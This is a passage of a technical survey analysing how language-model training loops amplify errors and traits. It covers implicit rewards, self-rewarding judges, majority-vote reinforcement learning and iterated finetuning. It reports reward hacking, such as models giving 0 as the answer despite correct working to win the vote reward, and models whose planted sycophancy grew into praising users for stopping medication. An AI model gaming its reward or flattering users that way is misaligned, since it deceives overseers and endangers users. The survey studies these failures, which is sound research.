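In a closed loop, the rewards on the right-hand side come from earlier policies, and the target reward does not appear. Swapping the two answers' labels only changes the sign of every term. An incorrect preference therefore grows or fades exactly as a correct one of the same size would.

Suppose the reference model stays fixed and gives both answers equally often, but the inference assumes a temperature of β′ while training uses β. The inference multiplies the log-odds by β′ and the optimisation divides them by β, so each round multiplies them by β′/β. Starting from odds of 2 to 1, the odds of A are:

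| Further rounds | β′/β = 0.8 | β′/β = 1 | β′/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.61 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 73.1 |

Ten rounds at a ratio of 1.2 raise A's share from 67% to almost 99%, even if A is the worse answer. At 0.8, the policy returns to the reference model, which removes a wrong preference but also erases a right one.

A ratio below one shrinks the log-odds towards zero rather than towards their correct values, so the error does not fade. In the earlier example, A's inferred lead was 1.39 and its target lead was 1. At a ratio of 0.8, the inferred lead falls to 1.11, then 0.89, then 0.71, passing the correct value in the second round and continuing towards zero. In the one-line model, a is the ratio, and each round also adds a constant error b, equal to (ratio − 1) × the target lead, so even a perfect starting reward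 would go wrong.

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a single round of this kind on real networks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and used the result as the teacher. They then had a fresh copy of the original model write its own answers, and scored these token by token with the teacher's implicit reward, using the original model as the reference. They multiplied this reward by λ, which corresponds to β′/β.

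Setting λ = 1 should in theory reproduce the teacher, and it nearly did. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, the original model scored 15.4%, the teacher 46.0% and the new model 46.5%. The new model's answers were about as long as the teacher's. Values of λ below 1 gave models between the original and the teacher. At λ = 1.25 the score rose to 48.0%, but at 1.5 training could become unstable and scores could fall.

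The gain at 1.25 depended on earlier outside information. The teacher had learned from correct answers, so its training had mostly moved it in a good direction, and going a little further helped. Yang and colleagues suspect that at 1.5 the model exploited tokens whose implicit reward was biased upwards. *REOPD* (2026) also warns that multiplying every token's reward by the same number can amplify extreme peaks. Two exact rounds at 1.25 would multiply the log-odds by 1.56, more than the 1.5 that caused trouble in one round.

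### When the reference model moves

Some methods replace the reference model after each round with the policy that the round produced. Suppose the next reward is the implicit reward measured against the previous reference model, so that it reflects the last change in the policy. If the last round raised the log-odds by d, the inferred lead is β × d. Optimising this reward from the new reference model adds d again.

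The log-odds therefore grow by equal steps. If a policy starts at even odds and reaches 2 to 1 after the first round, it reaches 4 to 1 after the second and 1,024 to 1 after the tenth. Raising β does not slow this growth, because the inferred reward grows in proportion and β cancels. Each round's penalty applies only to the distance from the previous policy, so nothing limits the total distance from the original model. Ten rounds have the same effect as a single round with β a tenth as large.

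After ten rounds, the loop has counted the first preference ten times, including any error in it, even though nobody has expressed a new one. In the earlier example, the lead implied by the policy, measured against the original reference model, would be 2.77 after two rounds and 13.9 after ten, while the target lead would still be 1.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use a loop with this structure. Each round scores new answers by comparing the last two policies, then trains with the latest policy as the reference model. The equal steps don't carry over exactly, because their method keeps only the best and worst of 16 answers and discards the size of the difference. They also had to correct a bias towards length. Otherwise, the winning answers in the first batch were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, and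 training on such pairs would pass the bias on. Their preferred version mixes in some original preference data, so the loop is not fully closed.

### When the reward is the model's own probability

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, which also serves as the reference model. As with the endogenous reward, each round raises the policy to the power 1 + η, where η is the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, and so multiplies the log-odds by 1 + η.

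With η = 0.5, ten rounds raise the policy to the power 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Odds of 1.1 to 1, which is nearly a coin toss, become about 244 to 1. Keeping the original reference model would have made a large difference. For the same η, the log-odds would have doubled and then stopped, leaving the odds at 1.21 to 1. (This works only when η is below 1. Otherwise the log-odds keep growing even with a fixed reference model.)

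Fu and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty as the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. They prove, under several assumptions, that the influence of this measure's starting value shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

The theorem does not seem to support that description. In the example, their measure falls from 1.91 to 1.004 whether the model's favoured answer is right or wrong. The loop has overcome the model's initial *uncertainty* but kept its initial preference. Their bound concerns how much probability the final model gives to its own favourite answer, and they say that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

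Majority voting has the same result. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the model answers a question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the most common one and 0 otherwise. With the current policy as the reference model, an exact round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), however narrow the majority was. If β is 1, odds of 1.1 to 1 become 3 to 1 after one round and 8 to 1 after two. He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the initial majority answer, correct or not, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more common.

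Their first condition requires enough samples. When the odds are 1.1 to 1 and the vote uses 101 samples, the less likely answer wins almost a third of the time. If sampling noise lets it win the first vote, it leads by about 2.5 to 1 after the update and will win almost every later vote.

### When the inference is noisy

Now suppose the temperatures and the reference model match, but each inference adds a random error to the log-odds, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Counting about 400 answers gives roughly this much error when the two possible answers are almost equally common.

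The log-odds then follow a random walk, which is the one-line model with a = 1 and b = 0. Their expected value stays the same, but their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds and reaches 1.0 after 100 rounds. They have no tendency to return to their starting value, because each round starts from the previous round's noisy policy.

A preference that starts at odds of 2 to 1 has about a 24% chance of being reversed after 100 rounds. Noise can therefore correct a wrong preference, which the other three loops cannot do when they run exactly, but it is just as likely to reverse a correct one of the same strength. Larger samples slow the walk without giving it a direction. With four times as many answers per round, the standard deviation after 100 rounds is 0.5.

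The random walk is only an approximation, and it breaks down when an answer becomes rare. If the next policy comes from counting the last one's answers, an answer missing from the sample gets a probability of zero and can never return. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works this out for models that predict each word from the few words before it, using counts alone. These models have no reward step, but sampling affects them in the same way. A word with frequency p is absent from a batch of M words with probability

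(1 − p)^M

A word that makes up 1% of the text therefore has a 37% chance of disappearing from a batch of 100.

In the simplest case, where each generation's text entirely replaces the last, this is what population geneticists call Wright–Fisher drift. A form's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but its actual frequency varies randomly until the form has either disappeared or replaced all the others. Its chance of replacing the others therefore equals its starting share. If two forms start at a 2-to-1 split, the less common one has a one-in-three chance of eventually replacing the other.

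With unlimited data, the drift disappears. Riis shows that the loop then has a continuous range of stable distributions instead of a single one it must return to. More data can make copying more faithful, but it can't establish which of those distributions is correct.

Experiments with small language models fit the theory well. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports on successive generations of models trained on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*, and measures the share of the original rare words still present in the training text. A drift calculation with no adjustable parameters predicted this share to within 0.028 in every generation. In a small transformer, keeping the most likely half of the samples made rare words disappear faster than keeping a random half. Keeping the most likely half adds selection for high probability, as in Fu and colleagues' loop, to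 the losses from sampling.

### What changes in real training

Neural networks do not copy by counting, and their errors may not average to zero. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that trained networks depart from Wright–Fisher drift by adding a bias in a consistent direction. This bias is b in the one-line model, and over many rounds even a small b matters more than the noise. A bias of 0.02 per round adds 2.0 to the log-odds in 100 rounds, twice the standard deviation of the random walk.

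Networks also give some probability to answers that were missing from a sample, so lost answers can return, though nothing in a closed loop particularly favours the good ones.

Early stopping changes how fast the policy moves over repeated rounds, and sometimes in which direction. If each round of the loop that multiplies the log-odds by 1.2 continues from the current policy but makes only half of the intended change, the multiplier becomes 1.1. Odds of 2 to 1 then grow to 6 to 1 after ten rounds, instead of 73 to 1, but they still pass 100 to 1 after twenty.

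The result is different if every round starts again from the reference model. Suppose the temperatures match and training covers 90% of the distance to the optimum. Each inference then attributes the shortfall to a weaker preference, so the log-odds shrink by a tenth per round. After ten rounds, odds of 2 to 1 have become 1.27 to 1. Stopping early can therefore slow the growth of a preference in one loop and erase a preference in another. An observer couldn't tell from the final odds alone whether the loop had removed an error or something correct.

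The calculations also treat each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. For 22 of them, training strengthened the model's initial preference, much as expected from the formula. But when they trained on six problems where the highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. A model can therefore become more certain of its mistakes on the training problems while becoming more accurate on others.

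## Models that score their own answers

The closed loops in the previous section compute a reward from a model's probabilities. Developers can also ask the model to score its own answers and then train it on those scores. This might help, because a model may recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the procedure that later work builds on. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A language model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round then has five steps:

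1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, adding a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the average is the reward.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

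They ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second:

| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement of the model's grades with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The answers more than doubled in length, which makes the win rates hard to interpret because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. In a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also judged the later models to be better. Mathematics and reasoning improved only slightly, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

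The last row of the table suggests that the judge improves along with the policy, but most of the judge's skill came from people. Without the grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings only 65.1% of the time. The examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds together added 3. The test also used answers from a fixed dataset, whereas in the loop the judge had to grade the model's own answers, which kept getting longer. Yuan and colleagues also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each training run, so the loop was not completely closed.

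### The claim that repetition repairs a bad start

The strongest claim that such loops correct themselves comes from Fu and colleagues. Their theory replaces the judge's verdict with the log-probability of the response under the current policy. The measure of uncertainty from the previous section, which they call the *policy condition number*, is

κ = average over prompts of 1/π(y\*|x)

where y\* is the policy's most likely complete response. A model that is certain of every response has κ = 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over M responses has κ = M. Long responses make κ enormous. If the likeliest response has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them 90%, κ is about 38,000.

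Their first theorem covers a single round and counts a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own top response a probability of one half or less. Below that threshold, the usual shortcut of picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely response. Suppose one response beginning with "No" has a probability of 40%, and two beginning with "Yes" have 30% each. The shortcut starts with "Yes" and produces a 30% response.

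For any algorithm that learns from n samples of the starting model, some problem exists on which the share of failures is at least roughly

√(κ₀ × log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the starting condition number and |Π| is the number of models the algorithm chooses between. With κ₀ = 100, log|Π| = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 10%, and getting it down to 1% would take 100 times as many samples. This is a worst case, built so that most prompts reveal nothing and the rest favour one response only slightly. A single round may do much better on ordinary prompts.

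The second theorem covers T rounds. It now counts a failure whenever the top response has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of failures is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability of a top response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the next most likely response. The second term in the brackets contains κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the effect of a poor start fades.

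Suppose a model starts by giving its top response 1% probability on every prompt, so that κ₀ = 100, and let c = 0.01 and n = 10,000. The quantity in brackets is then 20 after one round, 13.0 after two, 10.9 after three and 10.1 after five. It can never fall below 10, because the first term does not fade.

No choice of numbers gives a larger reduction than this halving. The definition of c includes the starting model, so 1/c is at least as large as κ₀, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays. A weak start therefore still affects the bound through c. Fu and colleagues also give the number of rounds after which the start stops mattering. It is proportional to log(cκ₀), which is zero or negative because cκ₀ can't exceed 1.

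The theorem also requires very large steps. If η is again the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, it must be at least of the order of √n, or about 100 in the example. (Fu and colleagues write β for η in one formula and for 1/η in others, and their proof uses the second meaning.) One exact round raises the policy to the power 1 + η, so odds of 1.1 to 1 would become about 15,000 to 1, and the policy would nearly converge in a single round.

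The theorem is therefore weak evidence that repetition rescues a model which one round could not.

### From confidence to correctness

The theorem concerns only the model's confidence in its most likely response. To conclude that the model will answer correctly, we must also assume that the response that is initially most likely is correct and stays the most likely.

Where that premise holds, self-scoring can improve accuracy substantially. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other four it gives the right answer 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 75% of the time. Its average accuracy is 46%. A loop that trains it to always give its most common answer raises that to 60%, because it now always gets the six right and never gives the right answers to the other four, which it used to give a quarter of the time.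 The loop can't raise accuracy above 60%, because that limit was set by which answers were most common before training.

Treating confidence as a sign of correctness is a form of misspecification, so sampling more answers does not help.

A reward can also favour different answers depending on whether it scores complete responses or only final answers. A model might give the right answer 60% of the time, spread over a thousand wordings, and a stock wrong response 1% of the time, always in the same words. A log-probability reward would favour the wrong response because it is the most likely single text, while a vote on final answers would choose the right one.

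### Three rounds of implicit rewards

Chen and colleagues ran their implicit-reward loop, which they call DICE, on Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-3-8B-DPO, two models already trained with DPO. Each round trained the policy for 300 steps on 9,600 pairs, which sometimes included some of the original preference data. They subtracted a penalty from the reward to correct the bias towards length.

For comparison, they prompted the same models to grade answers with the instructions from Yuan and colleagues, but without first training them to grade. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for length:

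| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, implicit reward | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr, prompted judge | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Llama-3, implicit reward | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama-3, prompted judge | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |

The implicit reward helped for two rounds, but the third round undid about three quarters of the gain on Llama-3 and even more on Zephyr. Chen and colleagues report no continuous improvement beyond three rounds, counting the original DPO as the first. They suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the fall, but did not test this.

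The prompted judge was less useful and less predictable. In round two, scores with this judge fell for Zephyr and rose for Llama-3. Zephyr's unadjusted win rate hardly moved, from 17.81% to 17.89%, so its answers were probably getting longer rather than worse. With one run per model, though, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

A late decline can have causes other than a bad reward. When Chen and colleagues continued DPO on the original pairs, Zephyr's score rose to 13.40% in the first round and then dropped to 4.96%. They attribute the drop to stale data and overfitting. Llama-3 did not decline under the same training.

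The implicit reward was at least reasonably accurate in round one. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, it matched GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, so the lead over the second model is not secure. The measurement was not repeated in later rounds, where it would have shown whether the reward itself was getting worse.

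Length was the error that mattered most. After one round on Zephyr without any original data, the results were:

| Length penalty | Average length (characters) | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.32% |
| Chosen to balance the pairs | 2,109 | 18.88% |
| Twice as large | 876 | 14.40% |

Almost all of the gain disappears without the balancing penalty. When half the pairs came from the original data, the penalty cut the average length from 2,600 to 1,848 characters and raised the adjusted win rate from 15.92% to 19.03%. The penalty worked because the designers knew about the bias and could measure it. A bias that nobody had looked for would have gone into the next round's training pairs.

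Replaying the original data helped less than one might expect. On Zephyr, the best score over two rounds was 18.88% with no replay, 17.87% with a quarter of the pairs replayed, 20.71% with half and 13.40% with nothing but replay. The score without replay is the same as after round one, so a second fully closed round apparently added nothing. On Llama-3 the best share was a tenth, and it beat no replay by only 0.6 points. (Chen and colleagues call the replayed pairs human preferences, but they come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the ratings.)

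### Agreement between successive rewards

When nobody outside the loop can check a reward, comparing it with earlier versions can partly replace that check. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares how the current model and its predecessor rank the same five answers. The *consistency rate*, C, is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then treats each preference as correct with probability C and reversed with probability 1 − C.

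With a certain label, DPO keeps increasing the winner's implicit reward relative to the loser's, without limit. An uncertain label makes the optimal lead finite. It equals ln(C/(1 − C)), which is 1.0 at C = 0.73 and 2.4 at C = 0.92. At C = 0.5 the optimal lead is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

They tested this on Llama-2 and Llama-3, both with about 7 billion parameters, and averaged the accuracy over five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions:

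| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama-2, external reward | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama-3, external reward | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

On Llama-2, CREAM prevented a collapse but gained about one point, while an external reward model, which used the tasks' correct answers, gained ten. On the stronger Llama-3, CREAM scored slightly higher than the external reward model.

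With plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, successive models ranked only 39% of pairs the same way in the first comparison and 46% in the second, against 73% and 92% with CREAM. This inconsistency suggests noise, which CREAM can dampen. But CREAM can't detect an error that both models share, and they are likely to share many because one was trained from the other. C is also a single number for the whole dataset, so it lowers the weight of every preference equally rather than singling out the doubtful ones.

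### Long runs on majority vote

Mathematics problems have right answers, so researchers can measure how self-scoring affects accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a loop that takes a majority vote over the model's answers to a small batch of problems, trains the model for one step and then repeats. Each step infers a new reward, so a run of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 small rounds of reward inference and policy optimisation.

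A majority vote is meant to be right more often than a single answer. If a model gets a two-answer question right 60% of the time, a vote of nine samples is right 73% of the time. If it gets the question right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 27% of the time.

*Co-RL* (2026) turns this into an equation for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the probability of the right answer, K the number of samples (an odd number) and C the number of right ones among them. Then p changes at a rate proportional to

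p(1 − p) × average of [ sign(C − K/2) × √(C(K − C))/K ]

The sign depends on which answer won the vote. The square root is zero when all the samples agree, because every sample then gets the same score and there is nothing to learn. With three samples, the expression is proportional to p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1). This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so a policy at exactly one half is balanced, but any small departure grows. When a question has many possible answers, the right one only needs to be more likely than each of the others, so even a probability of 30% may be enough.

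Both outcomes tend to become permanent. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats training as a race between the leading answers, and predicts before training which questions have an undecided outcome. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies cases where a wrong consensus drives the right answer out of the samples, after which voting can no longer select it.

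In a long run on many problems, accuracy usually rises before it falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. Tuning the settings only delayed the collapse, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

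They also tried four rewards for self-confidence, which failed in different ways. Rewarding a response's total probability made responses too short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token made responses repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution.

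Majority-vote training can reward a model for answers that contradict its own working. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of this training on science problems. One problem asked for a sugar solution and the other for the top speed of a wheel. Both times, the model worked out the correct result and then gave 0 as its final answer. All its samples agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports models answering 0, and in its runs the accuracy of the majority's labels improved briefly before falling almost to zero.

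The two-answer equation can't explain this, because 0 was surely not the most probable answer to most of these problems at the start. It probably happens because all the problems share one network. Making 0 more probable on problems where it is already the top answer also makes it slightly more probable on the others, until it becomes the top answer there too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) presents a model in which collapse is a joint effect of this kind, and finds a sharp threshold in the number of problems. Models that started confident never collapsed, even in much longer training.

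The results of He and colleagues are consistent with a threshold. In 600-step runs, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Their explanation is that a small set lets the model memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. The policy moved 0.057 nats from the reference model with 32 problems and about twice as far with 512.

The starting model also makes a large difference. On the same 17,000 problems, the accuracy of the voting reward fell almost to zero within 40 steps for Llama-3.1-8B and within 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for another 1.5B Qwen model that had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses as a low-compute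 test of which models are worth training. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define the collapse step by the reward's accuracy, which can't be measured without true answers.

Initial accuracy on the training problems does not fully determine whether training helps. One experiment used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong at the start. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet the model's scores on two competition benchmarks had improved. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whether the errors on different problems have something in common. Wrong votes that push the network in unrelated directions largely cancel, much like sampling noise, while a shared error, such as answering 0 to everything, adds up. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without ground-truth labels works.

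A model's verdict can carry more information when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, by having models check their own expressions and using the verdicts as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while its base version improved with only one of them.

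## Whether a trait grows when each model learns from the last

A loop can also pass on habits that nobody set out to score, such as flattery or gloom, when developers train a new model on text from an older one. The error here is an unwanted trait that the older model already has, and the new model may have more of it, less of it or the same amount.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chip-maker NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, planted with examples of reckless financial advice. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) To give a model a trait, they trained it on a small set of model-written examples, and the result was the *seed model*. In each later cycle, they trained a model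 on output from the previous one.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in at least one cycle from the fourth onwards. One unusually high score is enough to pass, so the test probably overcounts amplification slightly. But a run whose seed model scores above 85 cannot pass, because the maximum score is 100.

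### Training on the previous model's text

In supervised finetuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. Roe and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and started every cycle from the original model, so a trait could pass to the next cycle only through the text. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per cycle, Qwen3-4B's bliss score hardly changed, and in some runs the trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing.

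The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, belief in luck grew until the model scored close to the maximum, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by cycle six.

To see how repeatable such cases were, the researchers reran a selection of them with new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, 43 of 170 reruns showed amplification. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. Many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait, however, which makes the second figure less reassuring. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to 40, and two more examples took it past 80. Part of the fragility therefore comes from training the trait into the seed model, rather than from the loop that follows.

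They also trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate on a small scale how web text written by one model ends up in another's training data. They tested bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism on four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. The clearest cases used only 30 documents per cycle, and raising the number to 50 stopped the growth.

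When a trait grew, it usually damaged the model's text. The luckiest model mostly repeated emojis, and hopeless ones fell into loops of apology. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, since a model in that state is useless. But the protection is incomplete, because the models whose sycophancy grew stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

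### Training on a preference for the latest model

The results changed when the researchers used DPO. In each cycle, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, to imitate users who like each new version better than the old one. Training continued from the latest model's weights, and that model also served as the reference.

Under this procedure, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. Bliss grew strongly, belief in luck grew in most runs, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became very short and repetitive. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original. The growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning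 rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

Carrying the weights over does not produce this growth by itself. When the researchers trained one model continually on its own documents, with no preference involved, they found no amplification.

All the DPO runs used Qwen3-4B with at most a few hundred answer pairs per cycle. Nobody checked whether real users prefer the latest model's answers, so the experiment shows only what would happen if they did.

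### Why preferring goes further than copying

Suppose the original model shows a trait in 10% of its answers and the latest model shows it in 20%. If the next model is trained to copy the latest one, the target rate is still 20%.

Now pair an answer from the latest model with one from the original and always prefer the former. The trait appears only in the preferred answer in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs, and only in the rejected one in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. So when a pair differs in the trait, the answer with the trait wins by 18 to 8. In the Bradley–Terry model that is a lead of ln(18/8) = 0.81, and in general

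lead = latest model's log-odds of the trait − older model's log-odds of the trait

Optimisation divides this lead by β and adds the result to the reference model's log-odds, as in the closed loops. If the reference is the latest model and β is 0.4, the highest value in the experiments, exact training would raise the trait from 20% to 65%. The next cycle would start with a larger difference.

This formula doesn't explain why restarting helped, however. With the original model as the reference, exact training would still raise the trait to 46%. The likely explanation is that training was short. Each cycle made one pass over its pairs, usually 40 to 160 of them, and stopped well before the optimum. Suppose, for illustration, that a cycle adds only half the difference in log-odds:

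| Further cycles | Weights carried over | Restarted each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 63% | 11% |
| 5 | 98% | 10% |

When the weights carry over, each cycle adds to what the model already has, and the amplification factor is 1.5. The factor drops to 0.5 if training restarts each cycle, and the trait fades, as preferences did in the closed loop that restarted every round and stopped training early.

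On this account, restarting works only while each cycle's training is too short to reproduce the previous model's trait. That fits the exception, where the researchers trained for longer and the trait rose a little. A fixed amount of training from the same starting point can change a model only so much, which may be why the trait then stopped rising. The DPO seed models also scored close to the original model, so the restarted runs had little of the trait to lose or amplify.

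### Chains of learners and their prior

Cognitive scientists studied a similar process long before language models, under the name *iterated learning*. A learner sees some examples of a language, works out the rules and produces examples for the next learner, who learns only from those. Griffiths and Kalish analysed chains of ideal Bayesian learners, who combine the examples with a *prior*, their expectations before seeing any. They proved that such a chain converges on the prior, whatever language it began with, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts.

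In a simple example, there are two languages, A and B, and each learner's prior gives A a 60% chance. Speakers of A say "a" 80% of the time and "b" otherwise, and speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears one word from the previous speaker, updates by Bayes' rule and adopts a language at random with the updated probabilities. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that the next learner uses A is 39%, rising to 53% and 57% for the two after that and approaching 60%. If the first speaker uses A, the chance falls towards 60%. The same chain can therefore make a trait more or less common, depending on whether it starts below or above the prior.

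The distance from the prior shrinks to 35% of its size each generation. If learners hear five words instead of one, it shrinks only to 81%, but the chain still ends at 60%. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes the same effect in finetuned language models, where passing on 50,000 passages per generation slowed the growth of biases without stopping it. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that, in theory, a chain choosing among a discrete set of languages can preserve its starting language if each generation trains on slightly more examples than the last.

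Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). Their learners adopt the most probable hypothesis rather than choosing at random. The researchers conclude that a chain of such learners converges on a peak of the prior, unless a filter between generations excludes it, and that the prior's bias is guaranteed to grow. It does grow with a 90% prior for language A, because a single word can never outweigh the prior, so every learner adopts A and 90% becomes 100%. But growth isn't guaranteed for every prior. With a 60% prior, one word does outweigh it, so each learner adopts the language the word suggests, and the chain ends up using A half the time.

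In their experiments, models such as GPT-4 worked out from examples which objects switch on a light, then wrote new examples for the next generation. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over generations, the models increasingly concluded that the screen did not switch on the light. This happened faster when the instruction gave a stronger hint, and more readily when the examples were less informative.

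Filtering helped only where the original examples could settle the question. In one version, they left the screen's role open. Without a filter, an older GPT-3.5 ended with rules that fitted 4.8 of the 8 original examples on average, and checking each rule against those examples with an external program raised this to 7.7. But the share of chains that ended with the screen "off" rose from 70% to 80%, because the examples did not contradict that conclusion and the check could not reject it. As with reward ambiguity, the prior determines the conclusion when the data are consistent with more than one.

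Ren and colleagues also ran repeated DPO on Llama-2-7B, with another language model judging which answer was more helpful. Answers kept getting longer. Asking the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept most of the helpfulness, but too strong a preference made the model noticeably less helpful.

The mostly flat results of Roe and colleagues can fit this theory of growing biases, because the traits they planted were foreign to the original model. Qwen3-4B scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness before any training, so a chain that returns to its prior should lose the trait, and lose it more slowly when each cycle passes on more text. Their results roughly match this. The theory predicts growth for tendencies that the original model already has and the training data underrepresent, which their experiments with planted traits did not test. It also assumes ideal learners,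 and neural networks are far from ideal.

### Political slant in GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a political tendency that was present from the start. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continued passages from 1,518 American news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the untrained model's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist, leaving about 5% as left-leaning.

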